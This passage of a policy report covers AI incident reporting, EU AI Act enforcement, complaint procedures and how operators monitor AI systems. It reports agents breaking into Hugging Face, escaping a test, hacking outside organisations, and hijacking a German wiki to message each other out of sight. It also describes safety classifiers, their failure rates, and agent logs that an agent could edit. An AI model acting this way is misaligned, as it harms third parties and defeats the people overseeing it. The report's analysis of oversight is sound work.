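To enforce these duties, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider and, if the provider offers adequate commitments, make those binding instead.

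These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission first used them later that month. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised that possibility in connection with specific incidents.

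By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have ordered either company to restrict a model.

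The meaning of "undue delay" matters in one of these incidents. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI has since told the Commission about it, but that Regnier would not say when. If OpenAI reported late, the Commission has a simple case for showing that it will enforce the deadline, and if it does not act, other companies will reasonably conclude that they can wait.

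A more serious difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what this means when a model escapes from a test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not intend to test its models on Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was already on sale, which makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on the exemption. If both had been unreleased, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument, and an order to withdraw them from the market would have achieved nothing. The assumption behind product law, that a product becomes dangerous once people can buy it, is wrong for a model that can attack other companies' computers during a test.

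### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also require developers of frontier models to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. The two laws therefore now differ mainly in their deadlines.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who gets the report |
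|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
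| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as defined in California | 72 hours | State office for frontier AI |

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but a short deadline is of little use if the incident isn't reportable. New York adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, including the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed set a higher threshold for harm of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. But it also made incidents reportable when a model acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of such harm. That wording would have fit the break-in better.

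The state laws also give officials narrower powers. They rely on disclosure and penalties, and have no equivalent of the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn. A developer could report an incident accurately and on time but leave the model running. California has had to use its law on unfair business practices to sue OpenAI.

### Vague terms, duplicate reports, cost and delay

Companies complain that they cannot tell what they have to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. For example, the definition covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". If a chatbot gives someone poor advice about a medicine and a pharmacist then misreads the prescription, it is hard to say whether the chatbot led indirectly to the injury.

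The European Commission has tried to answer this with draft guidance and a reporting form. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The Commission also states in the draft that the guidance covers only high-risk systems, so it does not cover the Article 55 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to make.

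The complaint is fair, but it is not an argument against reporting itself. A company can send an incomplete report and correct it later, and act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing. A company that is unsure can therefore report at fairly little risk. The greater danger is that companies use the uncertainty as a reason to stay silent, as OpenAI may have done over RubyGems.

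Duplicate reports are a problem mainly for companies that other laws already regulate. A maker of medical devices must already report injuries under medical-device law. Article 73 therefore limits the maker's AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and does the same for certain other high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties. Companies in regulated industries can also add AI to their existing monitoring plans instead of writing separate ones. This solves much of the problem, but a company whose system fails in five countries may still have to report to five authorities, each of which could ask for something different.

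The objection about cost has had the most effect, because it helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules by a year or more. The amendment also lets small companies use simpler documentation and quality procedures. These concessions may be reasonable for a firm with ten employees. But postponing the rules leaves people such as the cleaner exposed to faults that a monitoring plan might have caught. The regulation's main reason for the delay is that the standards and authorities were not ready. That justifies waiting until they are, but it is a much weaker reason to exempt older systems after that.

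Critics also say that regulators are too slow for software, and an authority could not have saved Knight Capital. However, none of the rules above obliges a provider to wait for an official before it suspends a system. A new conformity assessment can delay a repaired version, as in the example, but providers can reduce that delay by planning likely changes in advance. The division of work between authorities can cause longer delays. If a national authority suspects a breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

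Staffing is probably the biggest practical weakness. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing the rules on frontier models had 36 people when its powers began. The amendment gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and promised it adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and, if necessary, to go as far as imposing fines and ordering removal from the market. With so few staff, the Office will have trouble convincing a company that the chance of a fine is above 27%.

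Even a well-staffed authority would meet only part of the cleaner's needs. She can complain to it, and it might then order the software fixed for everyone. But the articles on monitoring, reporting and recall are meant to make the product safe, and none entitles her to a new decision or to the rent money she missed.

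## The case for a right to complain and obtain remedy

The cleaner's refusal still stands after the company has replaced the March version and the authority has closed the file. If the subsidy is worth €250 a month and the city has paid her nothing from June to September, she is €1,000 short. The rules on monitoring and reporting do not require anyone to tell her that the refusal was a mistake.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 publicly documented cases in which people challenged an AI system. In one, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, restricted minors' access under pressure from the media and regulators before the courts had resolved any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In another, an Arkansas algorithm cut the home-care hours of nearly half the people it assessed. The state gave back pay to people who challenged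 their cuts, but it resisted an audit of the algorithm and kept using it until lawsuits and a public outcry led the state to abandon it.

One reason to start with the harmed person is that an agency's duty does not necessarily give that person a right. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) found that North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but under a document that expressly creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets, the person cannot use the document to enforce the duty. The paper proposes asking four questions of any rule: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. Incident reporting deals mainly with the first two, but the cleaner needs answers to the last two.

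Complaints also help people who have not complained. The cleaner's complaint led the city to find 31 wrong refusals. But people complain only if they suspect that something went wrong, and many do not know that software played a part. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithms. A right to complain therefore has to start with telling people, in the decision letter, that software was used.

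### Eight criteria for a complaint procedure

Principle 31 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not legally binding, lists eight criteria for an effective complaint procedure outside the courts. The criteria are general, but a city or AI company could put each one into practice.

| Criterion | What it means | A feature for AI complaints |
|---|---|---|
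| Legitimate | People trust the procedure, and someone answers for its fairness | The reviewer does not work for the team that bought or runs the system |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help with obstacles such as language or cost | Every decision letter explains how to complain, by phone or post as well as online |
| Predictable | Each step has a time frame, and the possible outcomes are clear | The operator publishes its deadlines and the remedies it can give |
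| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need | The operator hands over the inputs, score and cut-off, and funds independent advice in serious cases |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public learns how well the procedure works | The operator publishes how many decisions it overturned and how long it took |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Nobody has to give up the right to sue in return for a corrected decision |
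| A source of continuous learning | The operator looks for patterns and prevents repeats | Staff record the system version and type of error in a form they can search |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The people it serves help to design it, and the parties try to agree on a solution | Tenants' groups test the form, and an outside body decides if the parties cannot agree |

The last criterion applies only to procedures that companies help to run, and it is probably the hardest for them to accept. According to the UN's commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. An AI company that hears every appeal itself does not meet this criterion.

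*Access to remedy and the technology sector*, from B-Tech, a UN human rights project on technology companies, adds that affected people are the best judges of whether a remedy works. An operator could ask complainants a few months later whether they received the money and whether the problem came back.

### From first contact to a change request

The procedure below has nine stages. The time limits are examples for complaints about a benefit that people need to pay their rent. A complaint about a film recommendation could wait longer.

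| Stage | Record to keep | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The complaint, the decision, the system version, its inputs and the score | Accept complaints for at least six months after the decision |
| Acknowledgement | Date, case number and a named contact | 2 working days |
| Triage | Severity and the reason for it | 2 working days |
| Interim protection | What the operator granted and when it ends | 1 working day after triage if the case is urgent |
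| Review | The evidence and the reviewer's own calculation | 15 working days after receipt |
| Reasoned answer | The reasons, the remedy and how to appeal | 20 working days after receipt |
| Appeal | The complete file, including logs | 60 days |
| Search for similar cases | The search terms, files checked and errors found | Begin within 5 working days of confirming an error |
| Change request | An example that reproduces the fault, and the engineers' reply | Send within 2 working days of finding a pattern; reply within 10 |

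People must be able to complain about a system even if they never use it. If a chatbot falsely tells people that a teacher has a conviction for theft, he may have no account with the company, and a complaint form behind a login page would exclude him. The form also should not require people to explain what caused the error. The cleaner can write that the city has her wages wrong, but she cannot know that an update changed the averaging period. Staff need to save the logs as soon as she complains, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep them for only six months. Otherwise the city could accept a complaint in the sixth month and delete the evidence a few days later.

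The UK sets a fixed deadline for **acknowledging** data protection complaints. *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026), from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, explains that since June 2026 every organisation handling personal data must offer a complaint route, acknowledge complaints within 30 days, investigate them and report the outcome. DLA Piper's *New complaints handling rules under DUAA take effect on 19 June 2026* (2026) notes that the later steps need only happen "without undue delay". According to Osborne Clarke's *Data protection and privacy regulation*, an automatic reply is enough to acknowledge a complaint sent by email. The 30-day deadline therefore applies to a step that can be automated, while the answer to the complaint has no fixed deadline.

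Triage sorts complaints by how serious the harm is, how soon it will happen, whether it is reversible and how many people it may affect. Someone facing eviction next week goes ahead of someone with a misspelt name, even if the second person writes a better letter or is a paying customer.

**Interim protection** prevents further harm during the review. If all 200 people in the city's recheck had complained and the city had paid each of them €250 a month during the review, it would have spent €50,000 a month. Of that, €42,250 would have gone to people who did not qualify and might not be able to repay it. The city could instead pay only those whose documents appear to show that they qualify, as the cleaner's payslips do. For the teacher, the company can block answers about his criminal record while it checks.

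The reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to overturn it. They should work out the result from the evidence before looking at the software's score. They should have to give written reasons whether or not they agree with the software, because a busy reviewer will be tempted to agree if only disagreement takes extra paperwork.

**A reasoned answer** lets the person check the decision. "Your score was below the threshold" is useless to the cleaner. A better letter would explain that the system counted five €300 payments in May as a monthly income of €1,500, but that her yearly pay of €15,600 comes to €1,300 a month, so she qualifies. It would also say when the city will pay the arrears. If she had lost, the same level of detail would show her what to dispute.

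Appeals should go to an outside body, such as an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) or a tribunal, and interim protection should last until that body decides. People should also remain free to go to court. Arkansas argued that people who had lost care hours had to exhaust the state's own procedures before suing. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument, but those people had to spend time and money answering it.

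The search for similar cases starts once a reviewer confirms an error. The city would look for every applicant with weekly wages who was refused since March, and correct the wrong refusals without waiting for those people to complain. For the chatbot, staff would ask it about the teacher in several ways, then ask about other people with no criminal record.

A change request turns the complaint into work for engineers. It lists the inputs, the system's version, the result it produced and the result it should have produced. The engineers either accept the request or explain in writing why they reject it, and the complaint stays open until they reply. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, suggest that companies appoint a Complaint Oversight Officer, who could chase these replies.

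### Explanations and automated decisions

European law contains parts of this procedure. Article 86 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision.

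*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. But Article 86 does not oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision, so the city could explain exactly how it arrived at €1,500 and leave the refusal in place. The article sets no deadline, and it covers only certain listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, so the teacher could not use it against a general chatbot. Few people will probably be able to rely on it before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

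The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further for fully automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

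The cleaner's position is less certain. The city's automatic refusals are clearly automated decisions, but if a law authorises them, that law must provide the safeguards, so her rights depend on how well legislators wrote it. The city could also have a clerk approve each refusal and argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

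Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR also contains a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, described opinion as shifting in favour of one after an adviser to the Court argued that people should get the reasons for a result as well as the method. In 2025 the Court confirmed that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. So the cleaner may already be able to use the GDPR to get an explanation, before the newer law takes effect.

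### Why complaining to an authority brings no money

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. The complainant need not be the victim, so a tenants' group could complain about the city's software. But Article 85 does not promise complainants a decision on their case. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* shows, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures.

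The authority's job is to investigate whether the product is safe and lawful. It can order changes or impose fines, but the fines go into public funds. Compensating the cleaner would require establishing how much she lost and who owes it to her, which the Act gives the authority no power to do. Its findings could still help her if she sues.

The European Commission's *Recital 170* page justifies this arrangement on the grounds that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That seems optimistic. As Hollanek and colleagues point out, the Act itself does not guarantee compensation. The GDPR allows people to claim for damage only if the organisation has broken that law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, compensates for death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for financial loss alone. The cleaner would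 probably have to use the ordinary appeal against a benefit decision, and few people would hire a lawyer over €1,000. An enforceable duty on the city to correct its own mistake and pay the arrears would be far more useful to her.

### A model from social media

The EU's Digital Services Act already has a fuller procedure for online platforms. If a platform removes a post or closes an account, it must give reasons, and the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Someone who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform cannot leave them entirely to software. The platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives good reason to.

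A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the fees.

Most of this would transfer to AI decisions. The teacher could report the false conviction as someone reports an illegal post, and the cleaner could get an outside opinion without a lawyer. However, the independent body's decision does not bind the platform. That may be tolerable for a deleted post, but a city that ignores such a decision leaves someone without rent money. For decisions about income, housing, work or health, the outside body should be able to order a correction. The Act's rules also concern what platforms do with content and accounts, so an AI version would need remedies such as payment of arrears and compensation.

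### When complaints stop at the caseworker

An organisation can answer every complaint without learning from them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could happen in a Dutch city that lists its algorithms in a public register. The researchers studied Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare benefits to advise caseworkers on who is eligible. They interviewed city staff and held workshops with staff, employees of a municipal ombudsman and members of civil society groups, eight participants in all. The participants mapped who controls the tool and who hears about its mistakes, and the researchers used the maps to work out how the safeguards could fail.

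The city sends each complaint to the relevant department, which passes it to the caseworker responsible. An internal assessment noted that nobody tracked error rates. When asked how the city measured errors, its staff had written that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city sends incident reports to the developer, but participants could not tell whether these described people's cases or were only technical logs.

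De Troya and colleagues concluded that caseworkers might settle complaints one at a time, without anyone noticing a systematic error or asking the developer to fix it. They did not observe this happening, and their small study did not include the developer, which may have its own checks. But the danger is plausible because it could arise even if every caseworker did the job properly. If 29 people with weekly wages complained to 29 different caseworkers, each caseworker might correct one refusal and see no pattern.

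Sending the complaint back to the same caseworker also means that person must admit a mistake to correct it. The ombudsman might not be able to help much either. The city's assessment mentions "legal tests" of the tool but does not describe them, so an ombudsman could not use it to check whether Avola applies the law correctly. Assigning a different reviewer and keeping a shared list of errors that somebody reads every week would be inexpensive and would reduce these problems.

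### When the fault comes from a supplier

A city that finds the pattern may still depend on a company to fix it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair restores the person's earlier position, reparation compensates for the loss, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. For the cleaner, the city provides recourse when it stops automatic refusals, repair when it grants the subsidy and pays the arrears, and reparation if it also covers her landlord's late fees. The company helps with prevention when it adds months with five paydays to its tests, but either organisation may do nothing even when the other does its part.

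Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical hospital. One company's software transcribes what doctors dictate into patients' records. A second company's model uses those records to estimate who is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better on average but worse at certain medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model now underestimates the risk for some patients, so doctors respond too slowly.

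A patient's family would naturally complain to the hospital. The hospital sees a low risk score and blames the sepsis company, whose model has not changed. The transcription company sees that its accuracy has gone up and may not know that a sepsis model uses its transcripts. If the hospital switches to another sepsis model that uses the same transcripts, the fault may remain.

According to Hopkins and colleagues, a remedy has to be possible, and the parties have to agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it. The structure of the market affects both conditions. If one firm supplies everything, it can trace a fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault to a hospital that would struggle to switch suppliers. A hospital with many independent suppliers has more bargaining power, but may not discover which of them caused the problem.

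Pi and colleagues describe companies that tried to shift responsibility to others. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case remains unresolved. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the airline still had to compensate the customer the chatbot had misinformed.

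The best rule for the harmed person is probably that the organisation they dealt with must put things right first and can then recover the cost from its suppliers. A hospital, for example, is better placed than a patient to read contracts and demand logs. This rule can be hard on a small deployer, whose supplier may refuse any liability, so contracts or the law should also oblige suppliers to investigate change requests and share the cost of faults they caused.

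Under Article 89 of the AI Act (Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, 2024), a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned. If the rent software used such a model, the software company could complain this way, but the city and the cleaner could not. This route also wouldn't help with faults that break no rule, so for those the software company needs a contract that requires the model's provider to respond.

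### Too many complaints, false complaints and missing proof

A company whose chatbot has 500 million weekly users can afford to answer every complaint, though companies may object that they could never answer everyone. If one user in 100,000 complains each week, the company would receive 5,000 complaints, which at 20 minutes each would occupy about 42 full-time employees. A small firm may struggle when one fault produces thousands of complaints at once, but the search for similar cases helps, because staff who know the cause can correct a whole group of decisions together.

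Osborne Clarke reports that the UK regulator will use the number of complaints, and trends in them, to help decide whether to intervene. These figures can help find trouble, but they may make an organisation with a prominent complaint form look worse than one that hides its form. Regulators should also look at how often an outside body overturns an organisation's answers to complaints, and be suspicious of a large system that receives hardly any complaints.

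Some complaints will be dishonest, and chatbots make it easy to write hundreds of them. A politician with a criminal conviction could claim, as the teacher did, that the chatbot made it up, and get a true answer blocked during the review. Interim blocks therefore need to be short, and staff should check a court record or another reliable source before making one permanent. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. An AI procedure could copy that rule, with an exception for urgent threats to someone's safety.

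Proof is a harder problem, because the harmed person rarely has the logs and the operator may refuse to share them. When Idaho used a formula to cut disabled people's care budgets, it claimed that the formula was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues recount that the claimants stopped trying to prove what was wrong with the formula and instead argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. That argument helped them secure a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but Idaho had not fully implemented it by 2026.

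A complaint procedure can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with whether the decision was right. The cleaner's payslips prove it was wrong, so the city owes her the subsidy whether the cause was an update, a typing error or a careless clerk. The city needs to know the cause only to find similar cases and fix the problem, and it can investigate that with the company after it has paid her.

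When the harm is an injury, there is no decision to redo. If someone follows a chatbot's advice about a medicine and falls ill, the illness may have another cause, and a company should not have to pay merely because its product was involved. But the company should have to produce the conversation and the model version. If it has deleted or withheld records it had a duty to keep, it seems fair to presume that they would have supported the complaint, and to let the company try to prove otherwise. Similarly, under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

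## Can operators detect the harm themselves?

A complaint arrives only after a system has hurt someone. An operator that monitors its own system could act sooner, but some kinds of harm are easier to detect than others. Operators are fairly good at spotting outages and dangerous-looking text, but much worse at spotting wrong answers that look ordinary or harm that occurs after the user closes the chat.

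### Screening conversations as they happen

Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automatic monitoring. Safety classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers review whatever the first ones flag. Other software periodically searches the logs for problems that the real-time checks cannot detect. Of the 11 developers in their survey, six clearly describe monitoring their models' outputs and five are vague about it.

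Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a real-time system designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. While the model writes an answer, it computes many intermediate numbers. A simple classifier called a probe uses these numbers to screen the exchange, which takes almost no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. If the probe flags the exchange, a more powerful classifier evaluates the question and answer together.

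The first stage can be oversensitive because it only passes cases on and does not refuse anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% of traffic reached the second stage in an earlier two-stage version. In a month of real traffic, the final system wrongly flagged about 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. It also added about 1% to computing costs, compared with nearly 24%. At that error rate, 10 million harmless queries would still produce about 5,000 false alarms.

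A classifier detects only the kinds of harm its developers trained it to detect. The chatbot's false claim about the teacher's conviction, for instance, reads like ordinary biography, so a weapons classifier would not flag it. A defamation classifier would need the court records to identify the claim as false. The cleaner's refusal letter also contains nothing dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

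Harmful conversations are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, and 100 of them are harmful. The first classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second classifier checks everything the first flagged, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

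| | All conversations | Flagged by the first classifier | Still flagged after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | About 86 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At three minutes per conversation, staff would need about 500 hours a week to read them all. After the second stage, nearly half the alarms are real, and reading them takes about nine hours a week. But the second stage also filters out nine or ten harmful conversations that the first classifier had caught, in addition to the five that the first classifier missed.

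The 1% false alarm rate is easy to get wrong because the harmless conversations that reach the second classifier are the ones that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses or a novelist's plan for a poisoning. A company that tests the second classifier on ordinary conversations will find a far lower rate. If the true rate is 10%, staff have 1,000 false alarms to read instead of 100.

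Two classifiers may also miss the same cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gave the wrong answer. Classifiers trained from one model could well have the same problem.

In practice, a company does not know that there were 100 harmful conversations. Staff could read a random 10,000 of the conversations that the first classifier passed, but they would have only about a one in 200 chance of finding any of the five harmful ones it missed. Companies therefore estimate the miss rate by paying people to attack the system or by planting test cases, but those estimates cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

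### Reading flagged cases and searching the logs

Human reviewers are better than most classifiers at telling a novelist writing about poison from someone planning to use it, because they can read the whole conversation and check the account's history. But they see only what the software flags, and they may misjudge a flagged case, as OpenAI arguably did with the Tumbler Ridge account.

Searching the logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to build a classifier for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its model, Claude. Clio groups similar conversations, and Claude then labels each group. If a large new group were labelled "adjusting insulin doses", for example, Anthropic would learn that people were relying on Claude for something the company might never have tested.

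The label does not show whether the advice was good. A group of 40,000 conversations about insulin looks much the same whether the doses are right or wrong, and one dangerous answer is easy to miss among the rest. Someone with medical knowledge would have to check a sample. The log also ends when the user leaves, so the company can see what the chatbot advised but not whether the user ended up in hospital.

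### Comparing decisions with what happened later

A company that scores people can later check whether its predictions came true. A lender, for example, can check how many of its approved borrowers have repaid. Operators also watch for drift, which is a change in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. If many of the city's applicants start working for delivery apps, their incomes will vary more from week to week, and a score designed for steady wages will become less accurate even though the software hasn't changed.

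This method has a serious gap, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The rent-subsidy system has the same problem. An audit may find households that wrongly received the subsidy, but the city doesn't learn about households it wrongly refused unless they complain. If an update makes the system harsher, the city may see fewer overpayments and conclude that the system has improved.

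The city could fix this by having caseworkers decide a random sample of refusals by hand, without seeing the score. If 3% of refusals are normally wrong, a monthly sample of 40 will usually contain one or two mistakes. At the error rate the city found in its recheck, 31 in 200, the sample would contain about six, which is enough to start an investigation before anyone complains. At 20 minutes a file, checking the sample would take one caseworker about two days a month.

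The fault would be hard to spot in the overall error rate. If 5% of applicants get weekly wages and the update wrongly refuses a third of them, the rate rises by less than two percentage points. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, recommend that operators monitor the data, the model, its live predictions and the surrounding application together. They cite a review which found that most monitoring still focuses on technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, and less on fairness and privacy.

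However, checking more groups produces more false alarms. An operator that checks 50 groups every day using a test with a 1% false alarm rate will get about 180 false alarms a year. Simple tests also tend to assume that each case is unrelated to the last, but applications arrive in bunches, for instance after a factory closes. Pan and colleagues recommend statistical methods designed for data that arrive in sequence. They also treat any change to the model, its instructions or its tools as a reason to retest the affected parts, since earlier results may no longer apply.

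### Recording what agents do

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or an email account. Its final answer may not show what it did along the way. For example, an agent might book the right flight at the right price but pay with a card whose number it found in an old message. Only a record of each step would reveal the unauthorised payment.

Pan and colleagues therefore want logs of the agent's tool use, its memory, and the results of the checks that allow or block its actions. For an agent that keeps memory between tasks, the log should also record where each item in memory came from, what authority it carries, and whether the operator can undo its effects.

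These records help with failures that no single part of the system caused. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked, so an investigator has to trace the whole sequence to find the mistake.

Agents also take far more steps than a person could read. If a task takes 2,000 steps and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will raise two false alarms per task on average. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems in current agents may not keep enough information for an investigation. A log is also not much use as evidence if the agent can edit it, so the operator should keep both the log and the checks on the agent's actions out of the agent's control.

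Even a complete log covers only the operator's side. The victim of an attack knows the activity is unwelcome, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but the operator may see only an agent making many ordinary-looking requests.

### How often people notice first

The best figures on how operators find faults come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. The study compared incidents in generative AI services, such as those that sell access to OpenAI's models, with an equal number from the company's other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, and automatic monitors found the rest. For the other services, people reported only 13.7%.

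The monitors for AI services were also less accurate, with 11.0% of their alarms false, against 3.8% for other services. People's reports about AI services were false only 6.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the monitors' lower accuracy partly to immaturity. Nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from ones it built for other kinds of service.

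The 38.3% includes incidents detected by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by its customers, so it is not the share that outsiders found. The data come from one company, stop in early 2024, and leave out faults that nobody detected. Most of the incidents were probably also unlike the cleaner's case. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, about half involved slow or failing services, 36% failed deployments, and only 14.5% bad output or faulty content filters.

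Still, automated monitoring can measure slow service much more easily than bad answers, and Chen and colleagues note that users often find the bad answers. People therefore probably report a larger share of incidents involving wrong advice than of incidents in general.

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows why bad answers are hard to catch. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that from 5 August a bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Users soon complained, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed in late August. On 29 August a routine change increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

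Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and on 4 September fixed the first bug, which had begun a month earlier. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, complained for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company eventually found three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different group of users at different times. According to Fortune (2026), some customers cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The new tests may not have covered product changes,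 since the earlier bugs were in the infrastructure. These users were programmers who could tell that something was wrong and knew where to complain, so they were much more likely to be heard than people who receive a refusal letter with no reasons.

### A study of 480 public incidents

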